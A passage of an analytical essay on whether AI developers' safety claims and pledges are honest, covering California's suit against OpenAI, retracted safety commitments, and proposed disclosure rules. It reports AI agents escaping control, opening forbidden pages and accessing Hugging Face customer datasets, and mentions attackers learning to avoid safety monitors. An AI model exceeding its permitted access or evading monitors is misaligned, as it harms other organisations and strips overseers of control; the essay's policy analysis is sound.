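The gap does not prove deception. Some of the 80 may have been trivial, since a company might count an agent that opened one forbidden web page as a loss of control, or OpenAI may have found them after it published the 27. Whether the disclosure was misleading depends mainly on what OpenAI led readers to believe about the total. OpenAI deceived them if it presented the 27 as everything it had found while knowing of many more. Calling them examples would have been more honest, but readers would still have needed the total to judge how common such failures were. Bonta complains that OpenAI has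 refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knows about, so the state may not know whether the 27 were presented accurately.

A safety claim can mislead readers who make the wrong assumption about what it covers. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect customer data, but Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. These statements can both be true, because OpenAI presumably meant its own customers and Hugging Face meant its users. OpenAI's report of 26 August acknowledged that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, so someone who read the whole report would probably not have been misled, but someone who saw only the sentence about customer data might have been. Adding the word "our" before "customer data" would have prevented that.

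Bonta is suing under two general laws, both much older than advanced AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A fraudulent practice must be likely to deceive members of the public, but the state does not have to prove intent. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and that claim concerns OpenAI's conduct rather than its statements. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court may count many violations if a misleading statement reached many people, so the total could exceed SB 53's maximum.

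The state probably relied on these laws partly because SB 53's threshold is so high. The attack did serious damage, but nobody has reported anything close to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. The suit therefore also shows that general law can cover some safety claims that the new AI statutes do not, which is evidence against the idea that only a duty beyond legal compliance covers them. But the state acted four months after the attack, and general law depends on an attorney general with the time and the will to sue. A duty to substantiate safety claims would have applied before OpenAI gave the assurances.

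OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading labs have found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Pusateri added that OpenAI takes misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

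The reply partly answers the nuisance claim. If every leading developer has trouble containing its models, California should explain why it sued only one, and a court may find it relevant that the problem is technically hard. But the reply does little to answer the charge of misleading the public. A company that knows its whole industry has yet to solve containment has more reason to be careful about promising strict control. If other developers gave similar assurances without evidence, they should face the same criticism.

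OpenAI also faces suits over more familiar claims. The eight states that sued on 14 October accuse it mainly of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, since a rating is a claim to parents that the product suits children of that age. Florida had sued in June, alleging in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children. The eight states' suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than eight.

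### A claim that is probably true and poorly supported

California accuses OpenAI of giving untrue assurances. A developer can also be at fault for a claim that is probably true. Suppose a developer reports that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, and lets an outside evaluator review the report and publish its opinion.

The evaluator's best guess is that the developer is right, but mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It finds the evidence about the developer's safeguards thin and doubts that the developer's methods would detect a higher risk.

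The last criticism is the most serious, because a method that would produce a low risk estimate whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence either way. The developer's claim could still be true. Clifford's shipowner would be in a similar position if his ship had reached port, although he did not investigate whether it was safe and the developer did investigate its system.

The evaluator's reason for agreeing with a safety claim also affects how long the claim will hold. If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, the case weakens as models become more capable, and the developer could publish the same claim about next year's models with much less to support it. If the developer had instead shown that its safeguards would contain a model that tried to cause harm, the evidence might carry over to a somewhat stronger model, though someone would have to test that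 too.

Suppose the developer also showed the evaluator some examples that it left out of the public report, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. People who read only the public report would get too favourable a picture. The developer might have a good reason to withhold the examples, such as keeping attackers from learning how to avoid its monitors, but it could still tell readers that the full evidence is less reassuring than the published part. SB 53 requires developers to describe and explain redactions in the documents it makes them publish, as far as security allows, but not to say whether the missing material would make the model look safer or more dangerous.

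When only the company making a claim can check it, the company should, among other things, open its evidence to an evaluator who can criticise it publicly. This developer would have done so, but a review after publication cannot stop a company from publishing a claim with too little support. The developer should have written that the risk was probably low because its models could not yet do enough harm, and that its methods might not detect misalignment.

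## Promises about future safety and warnings of danger

When a developer promises to hold back its next model until better safeguards are ready, or warns that AI may escape human control, no record yet exists that could prove it right or wrong. By contrast, a developer that says its model passed 300 tests has a record of those tests. People still act on promises and warnings. A graduate may choose an employer because of a promise, and a legislator may draft a bill because of a warning.

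### Predictions, intentions and commitments

Suppose a firm that builds booking systems for clinics asks the developer about a security hole in the log-in code. "We expect to have a fix by June" is a prediction. The developer is at fault if it had no good grounds for the prediction, but not merely because the fix is late. "We plan to hold back our next model until then" states an intention. It is honest if the developer has that plan when it makes the statement. The developer may later change its mind, but it should tell anyone it knows is counting on the plan. "We will not release the next model until we have fixed this, and you can rely on that" is a commitment.

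The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that, roughly, if I deliberately lead you to expect I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. On this account, a company can commit itself through what it encourages people to believe, even if it never uses the word "promise".

A software firm can release an AI developer from a commitment the developer made to it, but the public has no practical way to release a developer from a pledge made to everyone. A developer that rewrites its own safety pledge is releasing itself, so it needs a reason that the people who relied on the pledge could be expected to accept.

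New evidence is the best reason to break a safety promise, if it shows that the promised step no longer serves its purpose. The company still owes people the protection that step was meant to provide, so it should offer something that protects them as well or admit that it can't. A rival's move is a weaker reason, because the company usually knew it had rivals when it made the promise. If it meant to be careful only as long as they were, it should have said so. The exception is when keeping the promise would harm the people it was meant to protect, and not just lose the company customers. Cost is the weakest reason, because people ask for commitments when they expect the other side to be tempted later.

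### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the team's work. The same announcement invited researchers to apply to join the team, so OpenAI was asking them to rely on the figure.

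The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as what the company had said the previous July. His version was broader than the original pledge, since software that filters abusive chat messages might count towards the 20%.

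OpenAI did not point to evidence that the research needed less computing power, or to anything a rival had done. The most likely explanation is competition for chips, which every team in the company wanted. The team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists, and OpenAI has never published the figures that would let anyone check the pledge. These facts weaken the possible defense that the four years run until July 2027 and that OpenAI never promised a yearly amount.

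### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first of its kind. It consisted of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy as a "public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind.

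Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the pledge, as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but a footnote contained an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

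In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever others do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (Anthropic, 2026).

The company gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in AI safety. Third, some of the stricter safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

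In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a franker account. He saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, and he thought such a pause would be a bad idea for Anthropic. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's risk assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have been so burdensome that staff had a reason to conclude it hadn't.

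The ambiguous tests are the right kind of new evidence, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But they support redesigning the threshold more than removing the pause. The distortion Karnofsky describes is also a real problem, though Anthropic could have reduced it by letting an outsider decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's fear that a careful developer would pause while reckless ones overtook it is a weaker argument than it looks. Anthropic concedes in its new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. The old policy already had an exception for this case, and using it would have obliged the company to press the US government for action. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it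 now starts with weaker ones and will add stricter ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused. It could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it made the change before reaching the thresholds that would have triggered the most expensive duties. Williams and Freund are right that a company shouldn't go on advertising a promise it does not expect to keep. But dropping the promise only stops the company from misleading people from then on, and some people had already relied on it.

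It is disputed how many people relied on the policy as a binding commitment. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. On Scanlon's account, that impression matters more than the footnote.

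The first critic went further and argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. That is a little too strong, since a parliament can repeal any of its laws, and they still bind people until they are repealed. But repeal takes time, and opponents get a chance to object. Anthropic could have given the pledge some of the same weight by announcing the change six months ahead and publishing outside comments on it.

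In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model. The same month, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor. Karnofsky considers protection against such insiders unrealistic in the time available, and he may be right. Still, a company that narrows a standard just as it takes effect should expect people to suspect that it couldn't meet the original one.

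Anthropic has since met some of its non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026, almost three months early, it finished building an internal system that finds ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as its paid outside testers do. The company set this goal and judged the result itself. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up. The company held back without a pledge requiring it to, but nobody outside could have counted on this, and it can end the pause whenever it chooses.

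### The same change at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised their own frameworks in 2025, and both made room for what rivals do.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | February 2026: keeps certain safeguards regardless of rivals; recommends stricter ones for the whole industry |
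| OpenAI | December 2023: will deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or below | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: will put a model on hold, or take other steps, if it nears a dangerous threshold before safeguards are ready | February 2025: adopting the framework's measures may depend on whether the rest of the field does |

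As conditions of its exception, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An exception that a company states in advance, with conditions that others can check, is much fairer to people who rely on the framework than one it invents later. But such an exception still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

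Google DeepMind reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them. That is true of protecting a model from theft, because thieves could steal a similar one from another developer. But the framework's phrase "may depend" leaves it so unclear when the company would hold back that the framework is closer to a statement of intention than to a commitment.

Each company can now cite the others' behaviour as a reason for its own reluctance to take precautions. If acting alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage, the natural remedy is a law that binds all of them. Williams and Freund make this point against Anthropic. In early 2026, they thought its efforts to get stronger rules fell short of its own argument.

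### Scoring the companies' pledges

Starting in July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limits. The most systematic check on earlier pledges, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that had signed against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only their public disclosures.

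OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may protect its models well without disclosing how. The scores therefore measure how well outsiders can check the promises at least as much as how well the companies kept them. OpenAI's high score doesn't cover its pledge of computing power, which was not one of the eight promises scored.

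In October 2024, Anthropic volunteered evidence against itself, which companies seldom do. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The lapses were small, and the company was again assessing itself, but reporting failures as well as successes makes a company's record easier to believe.

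### Sacks and Amodei

People who warn about AI are suspected of the opposite, exaggerating the danger. A company might exaggerate to make its product sound powerful, or to get rules that burden its rivals. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* notes that Anthropic issued one such warning days after it confidentially filed to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

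The dispute sharpened in November 2026, when Dario Amodei published an outline for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI is now advancing so fast that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

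David Sacks, who by then co-chaired President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms, so the accusation depends largely on which companies the law would cover. Amodei describes his plan as legislation for frontier AI, the most advanced models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that an earlier Anthropic proposal used thresholds meant to catch only models that could pose catastrophic risks. A business that adapts a small model to sort invoices would have no obligations under such a rule. Sacks has reason to worry that the thresholds might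 be lowered, because some safety advocates also want controls on small models that anyone can download. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute whether exemptions based on revenue spare them the burden.

Other parts of the plan do not fit the accusation of regulatory capture well. A compulsory wait before a new model can help build its successor would hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic, and give those behind them time to catch up. But the government could use its power to block a release against a challenger. The plan is not an obvious case of capture, because nobody can tell whether it would serve the public interest until the thresholds are settled.

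Sacks made a better argument in September, when he said that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that believes its own warnings can start with its own models. Anthropic has partly done so, by pausing releases and delaying the training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei answers that only a law can make every developer comply, and liability has the weakness of applying after the harm has happened.

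### Motive and truth

A warning may be true even if the person giving it stands to profit. Amodei's interests affect how much anyone should trust his claim that an AI system could escape control, but they don't make the claim false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning alone gives a legislator no evidence of it, much like a letter from a group that a developer has paid. The legislator should ask for the test results and incident reports behind the warning, and for the opinion of people who do not own shares in the company.

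Her caution should extend to Sacks, a technology investor, who told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic", and to companies that predict disaster from regulation. OpenAI told California legislators in 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested. The milder SB 53 is now in force, and anyone who predicted that it would do such damage can now check whether companies have left.

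It is hard to prove that a speaker does not believe a warning, but some conduct is good evidence of it.

| Where to look | Warning that AI is gravely dangerous | Warning that a rule would ruin innovation or help China |
|---|---|---|
| What the company tells investors | That the danger is under control | That the rule will cost almost nothing |
| What it does when acting is cheap | Leaves out inexpensive safeguards | Rejects a cheaper version of the rule without costing it |
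| What else it asks for | Rules that bind only its rivals | Permission to sell advanced chips to China |
| Whether it can be wrong | Names no finding that would reassure it | Gives no estimate of the delay or the cost |

A profit motive or a convenient date is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's warning came close to its share filing, but Amodei was publishing research on the dangers of AI in 2016, years before he co-founded the company. Real sacrifices count in a company's favour. Anthropic lost some sales by refusing to release its Mythos model to the public, but the refusal also advertised how capable the model was. A six-week delay in training is harder to explain as marketing.

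The strength of the claim about China depends heavily on the rule. A duty to report a flaw within 15 days does not delay any model. A 90-day wait might matter if the American lead is only a few months, and a developer that says so should give its estimate of the lead. Amodei should provide the same kind of evidence, because he rejects a general pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His support for restricting chip exports to China is at least consistent with a fear that they will.

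### Building what one calls dangerous

A company can consistently believe that AI is a grave danger and that it should build it, although critics often call this a contradiction. A surgeon can likewise think an operation dangerous and perform it. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that he can reduce it by taking part.

His case is stronger than the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He argues that a careful company at the front of the field changes how the others behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Such a company publishes safety methods that rivals can copy and attracts staff who care about safety. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Some evidence supports his argument. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and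 lawmakers in California and New York later required large developers to publish them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought it was too simple to say George must accept because the results would be better, since that ignores what it means for George himself to do the work. Many people would still forgive him for accepting.

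But George would slow the research down, and Anthropic has probably done the opposite. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei says a leading company has more influence on the others, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on what the industry would have looked like without it, which nobody can measure. Every developer can also tell itself that it is the careful one. Even if Amodei is right, the people exposed to the risk never agreed to let him take it on their behalf, which is a reason to want public rules whatever his motives.

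The defence also depends on Anthropic behaving differently from a less careful company when it matters. Dropping the promise to pause made that harder to believe, and pausing releases in November made it somewhat easier. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". To turn this statement of intention into a commitment, he would have to say what evidence would lead Anthropic to that conclusion, and let someone outside the company judge whether that evidence existed.

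## Turning ethical principles into rules that can be checked

AI developers generally agree that they should be honest about safety, but OpenAI and California's attorney general disagree about whether OpenAI was. A duty as general as honesty allows many such disputes. Where no statute or court has worked out what the duty requires, someone has to write it out in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether a company has met it.

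### Principles, standards and rules

A principle names a value, such as "be honest". A standard sets a test that takes judgement to apply, such as "safety claims must have reasonable support". A rule specifies in advance exactly what to do, such as "publish the test report with the claim".

The legal literature on this question mostly compares rules with standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule, so a driver who goes faster breaks it whatever the circumstances. Bodansky (2003), in *Rules vs. Standards*, compares a rule telling drivers to stop and look at railway crossings with a standard telling them to use reasonable caution. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and to apply afterwards. A rule settles what counts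 as reasonable before people act, while a standard leaves that to be decided later.

| | Precision | Fairness | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle: "be honest" | Gives little guidance on any particular claim | Applies to everyone, but each judge may read it differently | Insist that it was sincere |
| Standard: "claims must have reasonable support" | Depends on who applies it | Can allow for a start-up's small budget, but a developer may learn too late what it required | Argue that weak evidence was reasonable |
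| Rule: "publish the test report with the claim" | Anyone can check it in minutes | Everyone knows it in advance, but it makes no allowance for circumstances | Publish a report that does not support the claim |

Rules also tend to cover too much or too little, as Kaplow discusses. An engineer who answers a question at a conference without a test report available would break the rule in the table, but a company that publishes 400 pages of tests on short tasks to support a claim about long ones would not.

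Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) modelled the choice between rules and standards for a regulator that knows less than companies do about their costs, as is roughly true of anyone outside an AI developer. Under a standard, the regulator can see what companies do before setting a more suitable requirement, but companies that guessed wrong have to pay to adjust. Standards therefore look better when the regulator is very unsure of the costs and adjusting is cheap. A standard suits safety claims, which cost almost nothing to reword, but a developer needs to know the security requirements before building a data centre, because rebuilding it to make it more secure is expensive.

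A standard also needs someone to apply it. Courts apply legal standards, but when a duty goes beyond the law, the developer may end up judging itself, and it will probably find its own evidence reasonable. This is a good reason to combine standards with rules. A rule can require the developer to publish its evidence by a certain date, and outsiders can then judge whether it is good enough.

### Where the details can come from

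One way to work out what a duty requires is to ask, as Heath does, what an ideal regulator would demand. This helps in deciding what rules should cover, such as warnings about serious flaws, but it is less useful for setting the details. For example, an ideal regulator might have chosen either California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents or New York's 72-hour deadline. A company can also bias the answer by imagining a regulator who shares its views.

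The publicity test is quicker and needs no technical knowledge. It rules out a children's safety coalition that hides its main funder. But the test is more useful for rejecting a plan than for deciding how much a company must do. A developer could openly say that it runs 50 tests before it calls a model safe, and carry on as before, because most people don't know whether 50 is enough.

Rules borrowed from another field come with wording that people have already tried to follow, and sometimes to evade. But a borrowed rule may depend on an assumption that is false of AI. It therefore makes sense to decide what a rule should cover by thinking about ideal regulation, look to other fields for its wording, and apply the publicity test to any exceptions the company asks for.

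### Codes for lobbying

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* in May 2024. The recommendation is mainly for governments, though it encourages companies to follow it too. It asks governments to publish who is lobbying and for whom, which officials they approach, what they want and which documents they hand over. Lobbyists should disclose their memberships, any money they give others for lobbying, and gifts to officials, journalists and experts. Directors and senior executives should disclose outside interests closely linked to the lobbying. Governments should also ensure that a company's lobbying is consistent with its commitments on responsible business conduct.

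These provisions suit AI well. Unlike the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, they also cover lobbyists' objectives and campaigns aimed at the public. A law that followed them would have required OpenAI to disclose its funding of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future is harder to classify, because the recommendation exempts people who act "in a strictly personal capacity" and it is disputed whether he gave on OpenAI's behalf.

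Governments have applied this advice unevenly. The OECD has found that more countries now define lobbying and set penalties, but declining transparency about who really owns companies has limited overall progress.

A code from the climate field asks more of companies directly. In March 2022 a group of investors, including the Church of England Pensions Board, launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying. Companies must meet its 14 indicators or explain why they don't, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Global standard on responsible climate lobbying launches*. We Mean Business Coalition's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Reporting Template* (2025) lists them all. In short, a company should:

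- commit publicly to lobby in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, apply this to all its businesses and countries, and take steps to bring its trade associations into line (indicators 1 to 3);
- make the board responsible for oversight and a senior manager responsible for daily practice (4 and 5);
- review its lobbying every year, consult stakeholders, and set out how it will deal with associations that lobby against the goal (6 to 8);
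- publish the review and report what it did about any conflicts it found (9 and 10);
- create or join coalitions that lobby for the goal (11);
- disclose its memberships, what it pays each group a year, and where it has a board seat or an active role (12 and 13);
- publish an assessment of what its lobbying achieved (14).

The drafting of the standard shows how a principle can become a rule. Chronos Sustainability, the consultancy that led the work, proposed a transparency principle that companies should disclose their views on policy and be clear about their motives. Outsiders can rarely verify motives, but under the final standard companies should also disclose the annual fee they pay each association, which outsiders can check against the association's accounts.

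Companies still found ways round the standard. Hodgson and Rembert (2022) examined disclosures from more than 70 companies in *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action*. Many reviewed only some of their associations without explaining the choice, scattered the information across several documents, or wrote only that they do not always agree with their associations. Some counted the US Chamber of Commerce as aligned because it had made supportive statements about the Paris climate agreement. Investors replied that the Chamber had consistently opposed major climate policies over five years.

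The think tank InfluenceMap checks what companies report against its own database of more than 250 industry associations. Its *Corporate Disclosures on Climate Policy Engagement* (2024) found that no company had yet identified a case in which its own direct lobbying conflicted with the climate goal. Companies were more willing to find fault with their associations. Unilever assessed 27 and judged one misaligned and ten partly aligned, which matched InfluenceMap's view. InfluenceMap's judgements are open to dispute, but without an outside record, nobody could tell whether a company that reported no conflicts was being honest.

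An AI code could copy the disclosures of memberships and fees. It could also copy a deadline from the Spanish energy company Iberdrola, which gives associations 12 months to produce a credible plan for change if their lobbying conflicts with its climate position. If an association fails to do so, Iberdrola will criticise it publicly, ask it to stay out of the subject, or suspend or end its own membership.

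AI has no equivalent of the climate goal. Governments agreed on temperature limits in Paris, but have not agreed how fast AI should advance or which risks are acceptable. If a code required companies to lobby for "safe AI", its drafters would have to decide which bills qualified, and companies that disagreed would reasonably object. It is fairer to compare a company's lobbying with its own published positions. The indicator on coalitions is also unsuitable for AI, because a duty to campaign would add to the unequal influence that Arnold criticises.

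### Keeping an industry away from policy

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is much stricter. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Fooks (2017) describes it as the first provision of its kind in an international treaty. Member governments adopted guidelines for Article 5.3 in November 2008, according to the WHO.

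WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from the premise that the tobacco industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. Governments should refuse draft laws from the industry, keep its employees off advisory bodies, make officials sell any direct interests in tobacco, and penalise companies that give false or misleading information. They should also refuse any voluntary code that the industry offers as a substitute for enforceable law.

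Not all of this should apply to AI. Cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as intended, and doctors can study the harm without a tobacco company's help. AI models have many good uses, and a serious accident would hurt the developer as well as the public. Regulators also need to talk to a developer's staff to learn what happens inside its laboratories. Someone might accept the tobacco premise for research on AI far more capable than people if they believe nobody can build it safely, but even they would want officials to see the developers' test results.

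The provisions on public meetings, officials' investments and false information would make sense for AI even without that premise. So would the warning about voluntary codes, which applies to anything developers adopt for themselves, including the rules proposed below. A developer that offered to follow such rules only if legislators dropped a bill would be using good conduct to preserve a gap in the law.

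### Disclosure in medical journals

Drug companies often pay for studies of their own drugs, so medical journals face a problem much like that of AI evaluations. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted a uniform disclosure form around 2010 (Miller, Pinborg and colleagues, 2020). ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* makes authors responsible for disclosing everything that might bias their work or be seen to bias it, and leaves readers to decide what matters. Deliberately leaving something off the form is misconduct, and editors and reviewers with a conflict should withdraw from the decision. The form asks about grants, contracts and other ties over the past 36 months, according to EASE's *Declaration of competing interests*, which advises authors to declare a tie if in doubt.

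The published article should also describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data and writing the report. It should state whether the sponsor restricted publication and what access the authors had to the data. The ICMJE tells authors to avoid contracts that interfere with that access or with their freedom to publish.

An AI evaluator could adopt these rules almost unchanged. Its report would state who paid, who chose the tests, how long the evaluator had access to the model, and whether the developer could remove anything before publication. Readers would then know how far to trust an evaluation done under a non-disclosure agreement.

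The rules are harder to apply to developers, because a journal can turn away an author who won't fill in the form, but a developer publishes safety claims on its own website. The coin-jar experiments also suggest that disclosure can make advice worse, so an AI code should rely more on taking decisions away from people with conflicts of interest.

None of these codes specifies how much evidence a developer needs before it calls a model safe. The best precedent for such a standard is the duty of substantiation in American advertising law.

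### Six illustrative rules

The rules in the table illustrate how the duties could be written and are not an existing code. "Large developers" are those subject to SB 53's heaviest duties. The rules would apply whether a company wanted more regulation or less. Those on safety claims would cover small developers too, because a false assurance from a small company can also get people hurt.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What counts as a breach | What would show a breach | Exceptions |
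|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish every position on a bill or proposed regulation within 14 days of putting it to an official. Each quarter, list every group funded for policy work and the amount. | Large developers, their subsidiaries and hired lobbyists | A position or payment missing after the deadline | Officials' letters and diaries; the groups' accounts | Security details and trade secrets, but never the position or payment itself |
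| 2. If a trade association lobbies against the company's position, say so publicly and to the officials concerned within 14 days of learning of it. Report each year on efforts to resolve the disagreement. | Large developers that belong to an association | Silence after the deadline, or no annual report | The association's letters, set beside the company's published positions | Confidential details of the association's discussions, but never the disagreement |
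| 3. Keep a register of named conflicts, going back 36 months. Nobody with a conflict may make the decision it affects. | Large developers' directors, senior executives and staff who decide on safety | A missing interest, or a decision by someone with a conflict | Share records, contracts and minutes | Exact sums, junior staff's entries and secret contract terms go only to an outside auditor |
| 4. Before making a public safety claim, hold evidence that reasonably supports it. Publish a summary with the claim. | All developers and anyone who speaks for them | Evidence that is missing, inadequate or newer than the claim, or no summary | The dated file of evidence | Details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets go only to an outside evaluator |
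| 5. Correct a false safety claim, in the same place, within five working days of learning that it is false. | All developers | The claim still stands on the sixth working day | Dated test results and messages; archived web pages | If a correction would expose an unrepaired flaw or a trade secret, withdraw the claim and give only the details that are safe to publish |
| 6. Publish any change to a safety commitment with the old wording, the new wording and the reasons. Give 90 days' notice of a change that weakens it. | Large developers | A change with no reasons or too little notice | Archived versions of the commitment | Security details and trade secrets in the reasons; shorter notice in an emergency that an outside evaluator confirms |

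The exceptions let a company withhold details, but it must always admit that it has withheld something. The older codes protect secrets in similar ways. The OECD allows exemptions for confidential and market-sensitive information, the WHO guidelines protect trade secrets, and the ICMJE lets authors show a journal their sponsor contracts in confidence.

The first rule would replace a lot of guesswork about where companies stand on legislation. When the Future of Life Institute compiled seven AI companies' positions in 2025, it relied heavily on press reports. It found no public information on four companies' positions on the EU's AI Act: Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu. Hodgson and Rembert describe a proposal from the Center for Political Accountability that could extend the funding list. A company would require the groups it funds to report how they spent its money on politics, and it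 would publish those reports. Public First Action, for example, would have to report how it spent Anthropic's gift.

The rule on trade associations has a loophole, because a company that has published no position cannot be shown to disagree with its association. The rule should therefore also require a company to publish its position on any AI bill that its association lobbies on, or state that it has none. Under this requirement, Google and Meta would have had to say whether they shared the trade groups' opposition to New York's RAISE Act.

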